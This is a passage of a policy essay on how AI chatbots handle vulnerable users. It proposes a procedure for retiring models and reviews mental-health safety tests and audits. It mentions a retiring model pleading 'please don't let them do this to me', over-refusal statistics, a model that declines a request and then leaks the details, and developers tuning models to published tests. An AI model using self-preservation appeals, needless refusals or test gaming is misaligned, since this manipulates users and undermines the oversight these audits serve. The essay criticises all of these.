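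Encouraging users to turn to other people is less certain to work. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the text chatbot reminded users of the value of human connection in about 23% of its messages. Yet for the same time spent, its users ended up more dependent than people who used the voice versions. General advice is easy to ignore, so an offer to help Maya suggest lunch on Saturday might work better, though these trials didn't test that.

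Fang and colleagues suggest making a chatbot more emotionally distant as use increases. That could feel like rejection to someone who has just confided in it, and in their trial the neutral voice had some of the worst results among heavy users. A steadier manner from the first day seems safer. Kirk and colleagues found that people came to like the relationship-avoiding versions more over the month, so a provider that relies on single-session tests to choose its model's manner may choose wrongly.

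### What a clinician owes at the end

The American Medical Association's ethics code allows doctors to stop treating a patient, but requires them to give enough notice for the patient to find someone else and to help transfer care when appropriate. Under the ethics code for American psychologists, therapists should likewise prepare clients for the end of therapy and suggest alternatives.

These rules don't bind Maya's provider, but the reason for them also applies to it, because she has come to rely on its help. The rules govern how a service ends and don't require it to continue forever. A company may have to end a service because it runs out of money or discovers that a model is dangerous.

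### Replika and GPT-4o

Replika failed this standard in February 2023, when the company suspended erotic role-play without warning, under regulatory and safety pressure. The companions remained available, but many users no longer recognised them. Shevlin quotes one user who said the company had as good as "lobotomized" the companion, and that "the person I knew is gone". The company may have had good reasons for the change, but it could still have warned people.

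OpenAI made a similar mistake in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users described losing a friend or companion. After the backlash, OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, leaving equally attached people on the free plan without it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give plenty of notice if it withdrew the model again.

In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but given ChatGPT's size, that could be hundreds of thousands of people who had made an effort to keep using it. Some again wrote publicly about their grief. Two weeks' notice was better than none, but it was short for people who had relied on the model for more than a year, and the removal was set for the day before Valentine's Day.

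OpenAI had a strong case for retiring GPT-4o, given its record. A doctor who learns that a drug is harming a patient should take her off it, but also plan the withdrawal and see her afterwards.

### Which endings do most harm

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 changes by AI companies that disrupted users' relationships with a chatbot. In 20 cases the company gave no adequate notice, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as an export of conversations or temporary access to the old version. For 19 of the changes, the paper also uses software to classify about seven million Reddit posts and comments from before and after.

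After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%. If one post in a hundred had done so before, about 1.1 in a hundred would afterwards. The odds rose by 10.1% for anxiety and 5.8% for stress, though the increase in stress later faded gradually. The kind of change mattered more. When a company removed something the relationship depended on, such as the model itself, the odds of suicidal language ended up 46% higher than after milder changes. When the company offered no practical help, the odds of language expressing loneliness were 49% higher.

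These figures are rough. With only 19 events, the second could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 108%. Do and colleagues also mostly chose changes that had provoked complaints, and Reddit posts are not diagnoses. Lack of notice made no clear difference on the first day, but depressed language then grew faster where notice had been poor. An earlier experiment they cite found that a warning reduced people's sense of loss, especially among the most attached. Notice is worth giving, but companies should also offer practical help, which is harder. Soulmate, a companion app, gave its users about a week's notice and no practical help before it shut down.

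### A procedure for retiring a model

A provider could apply the clinician's rule in five steps. The periods are starting points, since nobody has tested them.

1. **Assess the loss.** Before setting a date, staff ask what people use the model for and which of them would lose something they rely on.
2. **Give notice.** Users hear at least 90 days ahead, inside the app, what will change, what will stay and why. If the model is dangerous, the provider restricts the harmful behaviour at once and shortens the period.
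3. **Let people keep their data.** Each user can download her conversations and saved memories in a readable form, and delete the provider's copies.
4. **Change gradually.** The old and new models run side by side, on free and paid plans alike, so that people can move across and go back.
5. **Support the most attached.** The provider offers extra time and a way to reach a trained person, and adds staff for the first fortnight after the switch.

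Running the old and new models side by side costs the most, because the provider has to keep paying for computers and safety staff for a model it wants to retire. It can limit this cost by closing the old model to new users on the day it announces the retirement.

Developers should also test how the old model talks about its own retirement. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 44% of people chose to say goodbye to their chatbot at the end, so many users will want a last conversation. A reply such as "please don't let them do this to me" would be an especially manipulative farewell.

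### Retiring Maya's model

Suppose the provider had planned to replace Maya's model in week eight. Under this procedure, it would have told her before she mentioned hopelessness in week six. That remark should then delay her switch. The provider should keep her on the model she knows while the safety note about the remark is active, provided that model handles distress safely, and move her once the note has expired and she seems steadier.

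In the meantime, she can try the new model on spreadsheets, where a change in the model's manner matters least. The provider should transfer her saved preferences and any active safety note to the new model, but it should transfer what she said about her marriage only if she chooses, since some people would rather start again without it.

If she tells the old model that it's the only one she can talk to, it should treat that as a possible sign of danger and ask about it. It could then say, "This version is closing on the 30th. You can keep everything we've written, and the new one can help you in the evenings, though it will sound different. I'd like you to have a person to talk to as well. Shall we write to your sister now?"

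## Testing whether a system meets the standard

Before a provider moves Maya to a new model, it needs to know how that model will treat her. An auditor has to examine what users disclose, how the model responds, and whether these exchanges change over weeks, because one good reply in a demonstration isn't enough evidence.

### Matching each disclosure to its reply

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined about 47,000 turns of conversation this way. They sorted users' messages into five categories, including inner distress, distress about an outside event, and strongly held beliefs. They sorted the chatbots' replies into seven, including advice, follow-up questions and agreement. Another reply category combined disagreeing, setting a boundary and referring the user elsewhere. They then estimated how likely each kind of reply was after each kind of message. Users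 of Replika and Character.AI donated 145 of the transcripts. The rest came from a study in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks, with memory switched on.

When users described inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely to give advice than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant type of response, probably because the transcripts covered 112 characters.

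The change over time matters more for Maya. After a user expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 became 8.3 percentage points less likely each week to ask a follow-up question, a fall of about 25 points between the first week and the fourth. The share of replies in the combined category rose by 3.7 points a week. Boundary-setting made up 55% of that rise, referral 37% and disagreement 8%. The mix of users' disclosures did not detectably change. Taken together, the two trends make the chatbot seem to be withdrawing from the conversation, though the fall in questions alone could be innocent, since a friend also asks fewer questions as she gets to know someone.

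These estimates have weaknesses. People chose which transcripts to donate, so differences between the products partly reflect who took part. Another language model labelled the messages, and it identified only about a third of the replies in the combined category. The labels also record the kind of reply a user received, but not whether it was the right one. Still, a test confined to one chat could not have detected the drift.

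### What each method can show

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted single messages | How often a model answers a known dangerous question, over hundreds of repeats | How it handles a danger that only earlier messages reveal |
| Simulated long conversations | Whether it notices hints, asks about them and stays steady | How real people in distress write and react |
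| Review of real logs | What happened to actual users, including things no tester imagined | What happened in conversations that nobody picked out for review |
| Grading by clinicians | Whether a reply fits professional practice | Whether it helped the user |
| Outcomes in users | Whether people fared better or worse | Which replies made the difference, or how often rare disasters happen |

VERA-MH, a free test from the American mental health company Spring Health, uses simulated conversations to test how chatbots respond to suicide risk (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, *VERA-MH*, 2026). One language model plays a user based on one of 100 clinician-checked character descriptions, and the chatbot under test replies for up to 30 turns. Another model then grades the conversation using up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. The questions cover whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about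 it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and kept to the limits of an AI.

The developers also had to correct the simulated users. Early versions wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely, so the developers told them to leave once the conversation stopped being useful. Many then left in apparent frustration, as real users might. Testing one provider's model costs about 220 dollars, so it would be hard for any company to argue that it can't afford the test.

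VERA-MH would still miss Maya's problem because it grades each conversation independently. An assistant that forgot her week-six remark would lose no marks in week seven. It also grades only the text of the replies, not pop-up warnings or human review. A provider could therefore pass with a broken safety note, or fail despite having an excellent system for alerting someone.

Auditing real conversations avoids the need for simulated users. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations that users of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, had agreed to share. Four of the six researchers work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. A language model screened every conversation four times, and clinical psychologists read those that it flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had missed. They found three mentions of self-harm for which the user had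 not received crisis resources, and no such cases for suicide risk.

Ash did much worse on published test questions, partly because researchers write such questions to be dangerous and partly because this team ran them without the classifier. The difference is a good reason not to treat a test score as a forecast of harm. But the audit of real logs also has flaws. Psychologists did not read a conversation if both automatic systems missed the hint in it. A conversation also passed if the user received crisis resources, whatever else the chatbot wrote, so a phone number alone would have counted as a success.

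### How often clinicians disagree

Clinicians don't always agree on what a good reply is. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, asked six clinicians to grade 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Three of the six rated each conversation on five dimensions, for a total of 450 items. At least one of the three dissented on 25% of the items, and on average two clinicians disagreed on 17%. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

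That is respectable for a new field, but some of the disagreements were stark. In the most common kind, over a quarter of the total, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm". The clinicians differed most over whether the chatbot had properly guided the user to human care. All six worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the same scoring guide, so clinicians from different clinics might agree less. OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time (see the discussion of detection).

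An AI judge agreed well with the clinicians' majority view (0.81) but was less reliable on the worst replies. The four judge models that Bentley and colleagues tried caught between 77% and 85% of the ratings that clinicians put in the most harmful category, so an audit that relied on one of them alone could miss about one serious failure in five.

The clinicians also found the simulated users' way of communicating only "somewhat realistic", and their ratings of how openly a user talked about suicide matched the developers' intention just 36.5% of the time. The test may therefore contain fewer users who only hint at suicide than planned, and such people are the hardest to help.

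### The first wave of studies

Three studies from 2025 shaped the current tests. Before their study of delusional spirals, Jared Moore and colleagues gave models short descriptions of people with mental illnesses and asked, for example, whether the model would work closely with the person. The models expressed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression, and newer models were no better. In a second experiment, a user mentioned a painful event and then asked a factual question that could help someone plan a suicide. Some chatbots, including ones sold for therapy, supplied the facts. Maya's question in week seven raises the same problem, except that her two remarks are in separate chats.

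Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, wrote 30 questions about suicide, and 13 clinicians rated how risky each would be to answer. The researchers put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always gave direct answers to the least risky questions and never to the riskiest. For questions between those extremes, the chatbots' behaviour did not track the clinicians' ratings.

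Zainab Iftikhar and colleagues at Brown University asked trained peer counsellors to talk to models instructed to act as cognitive behavioural therapists, and asked clinical psychologists to review simulated sessions. The researchers listed 15 ethical risks in five groups: ignoring the client's circumstances, collaborating poorly, feigning empathy, discriminating unfairly, and mishandling crises. The list can't show how common each risk is, but it includes failures that tests of suicide risk leave out, such as a chatbot lecturing a client who needed to think aloud.

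Stamatis and colleagues put the RAND questions to newer models. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 all answered the lowest-risk questions directly every time. On the high-risk questions, one level below the top, they did so 34%, 79% and 56% of the time respectively, so newer models weren't necessarily more cautious. At the top level, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 almost never answered directly. GPT-5.1 did so 14% of the time, mostly because it answered one question directly in 81% of attempts, which shows that an average can hide frequent failures on a single question.

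Ash answered 11% of all questions directly, compared with 54% for GPT-5. Stamatis and colleagues include both figures in their ranges for "enabling or harmful content", which is unfair to GPT-5 because its average includes harmless questions that it was right to answer. In one medium-risk question, a person says they are having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice, and refusing to give any would be the worse mistake. Ash directly answered 5% of the lowest-risk questions.

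### Results for newer models

The laboratories' own tests show large but uneven improvements. OpenAI reported that on a set of difficult mental health conversations, the default version of GPT-5 scored 0.251 out of 1 in August 2025 and 0.944 after an update that October. Its successor, GPT-5.1 Instant, scored 0.883, and the version of GPT-5.1 that reasons before it answers scored only 0.684. A user's safety could therefore depend on which version she chose.

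OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests on conversations much like Maya's, in which the whole conversation reveals an intention to do harm but no single message does. OpenAI reports significant gains on all of these tests, some of which also gave the model safety signals from earlier chats. It builds its hardest tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, so the scores don't estimate how often ordinary users encounter failures.

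Anthropic's results show how hard it is to compare scores over time. In its tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic rated 56% of Claude Opus 4.1's replies appropriate, 78% of Sonnet 4.5's and 86% of Opus 4.5's. *Section 8*, an online summary of a later Anthropic system card, gives 64% for Opus 4.6 and 94% for Mythos Preview, and attributes the increase between those two to updated graders. Part of the apparent collapse and recovery across the five figures may therefore come from changes in grading. A provider that changes its grading should run the old model through the new test and publish both results.

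Newer models can also do worse than older ones. In June 2026, Anthropic reported some regressions in how Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It addressed them largely by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives on claude.ai, its chat service. Such instructions can make a large difference. In the September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that across 16 kinds of harmful request, the model gave a harmless reply 94.67% of the time without a system prompt and 99.53% of the time on claude.ai. A small company that builds a companion on the bare model gets none of that protection unless it writes good instructions itself. Auditors should therefore test the finished product, with its instructions, memory and filters in place.

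Outside tests have had similar results. The company Mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and ran them on six models. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models generally handled explicit risk better than less clear cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score. GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harm, though GeekWire reports that the evaluators thought it wasn't always proactive enough.

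Belli and colleagues have since run VERA-MH on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. They report a grid of 20 figures for each model instead of a single score, because companies would be tempted to chase a single score. Developers can use the grid to find what to fix, but it doesn't establish which model is acceptable for a buyer. Spring Health's *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026) acknowledges that the field has no common definition of "safe enough".

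### Four kinds of failure

| Failure | What Maya would see | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cue | A plain answer about tablets, with no mention of last week | Shrinking, but still a weakness when the danger is indirect |
| Agreement with a harmful belief | "You're right, nobody will want you again" | Much smaller in the best models, uneven between companies |
| Over-refusal | "I can't discuss medication" | Shrinking in general-purpose assistants |
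| Empty referral | A crisis number and nothing else | No clear improvement |

A chatbot can miss a cue by noticing a hint but not following it up. In Bentley and colleagues' sample, the AI judge put half of the conversations in the most harmful category on one dimension because the chatbot had not established whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. GPT-6 Astra's gains on ambiguous conversations suggest that training can reduce this failure.

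Models now vary widely in how much they agree with harmful beliefs. IBTimes UK describes tests with a delusional character called Lee, in which GPT-4o and Gemini went along with his beliefs. When Lee wanted to write his relatives a letter explaining his theories, Gemini told him they would hear only a "mental breakdown". GPT-5.2 refused to write the letter he wanted and proposed a different message, while Claude Opus 4.5 urged him to log off. The testers rated only those two models low-risk.

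Reducing refusals has had drawbacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests and adds fewer judgmental caveats than earlier models. Anthropic reports a similar improvement in refusals for Claude Opus 5, but also found its replies too long and detailed in some conversations about reducing harm. Fable 5.1 sometimes declined a dangerous request and then supplied practical details close to what the user had asked for. A test that counts only refusals would give credit for both kinds of reply.

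Current tests are most likely to overlook empty referral. If a test awards full marks whenever a helpline number appears, it gives developers no reason to make the model do more. Such a test would score GPT-4.1's drift towards boundaries and referrals as an improvement. VERA-MH is better designed here because it marks a chatbot down for giving resources in an overwhelming or poorly targeted way, or for ignoring what stops the user from seeking help. But clinicians disagreed most on this dimension, at 34%, so the scores are a weaker guide for developers on how to improve.

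### Comparing chatbots with the help people would otherwise get

Supporters object that these tests compare chatbots with an attentive clinician whom most people will never see. Stamatis and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6.9% of people with mental health disorders worldwide receive effective treatment. In the United States, fewer than one in five psychiatrists can see new patients, and the median wait is between 43 and 67 days. Someone who would otherwise have no help may be better off with an imperfect chatbot.

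Trials of chatbots built for therapy give this argument some support. In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot whose language model they had trained on therapy dialogues written by experts. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. Among people with depression, symptom scores fell by about 6.1 points on a 27-point scale in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. The 3.5-point difference is large for such a short treatment. The widely quoted 51% reduction in symptoms is for the Therabot group alone, so it includes some improvement that would have happened anyway.

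A waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it know they are getting nothing. In an earlier trial with a better comparison, Kathleen Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2017) gave 70 young adults either Woebot, a chatbot with scripted replies, or an electronic book about depression. After two weeks, depression had fallen more in the Woebot group.

Neither result transfers easily to Maya's assistant. The Dartmouth team excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, and its staff monitored the messages and stepped in when necessary. Therabot also had a defined treatment to deliver, whereas Maya's assistant has no treatment to deliver and nobody monitoring its messages. Without the assistant, Maya would still have her doctor and her sister. Huang and colleagues' Reddit study found people using chatbots alongside friends and therapists as well as in place of them.

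Comparing a chatbot with no help makes sense for a government deciding whether to ban such chatbots, but not for judging whether a provider took reasonable care. For that, the provider should compare its assistant with the same assistant after an affordable improvement. A rural clinic that could have used a clean needle can't excuse a dirty one by pointing out that the next clinic is a day's drive away. Likewise, when better standing instructions remove nine tenths of the harmful replies, as they did for Fable 5.1, a provider can't justify leaving them out by arguing that users were still better off than with no chatbot.

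### An illustrative audit for Maya's assistant

The sample sizes below depend on how rare a failure the auditor wants to rule out. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a useful rule:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

An auditor who sees no failures in 300 tests can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. If an AI judge catches only 80% of failures, the same confidence requires 375 tests. The table uses 400 tests. Its figures are illustrative, and clinicians and users should help set the real ones.

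| Stage | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 50 risky and 50 harmless messages, 20 times each | At least 99% of replies to risky messages are safe, and the assistant refuses no more than 2% of harmless ones |
| Paired chats | 400 simulated users who mention hopelessness and ask about stopping a medicine in a new chat within 30 days, and 400 who ask without the earlier remark | No dangerous replies. It answers and asks about suicide in 95% of the first group, and asks no more than 10% of the second |
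| A month of use | 100 simulated users who each disclose distress four times a week for four weeks | Follow-up questions fall by no more than 10 points between the first week and the last |
| Clinician grading | 200 of these conversations, half of which the AI judge had passed, with three clinicians for each | Two of the three never rate a conversation harmful if the judge had passed it |
| Real logs | 1,000 conversations a month from users who consent, half of them unflagged | No clear sign of danger without a suitable response |
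| Outcomes | 2,500 volunteers, randomly assigned to the old or new model for eight weeks | Loneliness and depression are not worse with the new model by more than a tenth of a standard deviation |

The paired chats are the most important stage for Maya. The test includes the second group because an assistant could pass the first half by asking everyone about suicide, which would annoy many people who only had side effects.

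Reviewers would waste most of their time if they chose real logs at random. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so a random sample of 1,000 users would include one or two. Reviewers should read flagged conversations to check how the assistant responded, and unflagged conversations from people who often confide in it, because a missed hint is more likely there.

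The outcome trial comes last because nobody should assign volunteers to a model that has failed the earlier stages. With 2,500 people, it would have about an 80% chance of confirming that a new model was not worse by more than this margin, if the two models were equal. A trial of this size is far too small to measure deaths, so it can't replace the tests of dangerous replies.

An outside auditor should write the simulated users and keep them secret. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that developers could tune a model to VERA-MH's published characters, and a provider under pressure to release a model might do the same with characters it wrote itself. The provider should also repeat the audit whenever it changes the model, its standing instructions or its memory. If the new model passes the single-message tests but fails the paired chats, Maya should stay on the old model, provided it has passed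 them.
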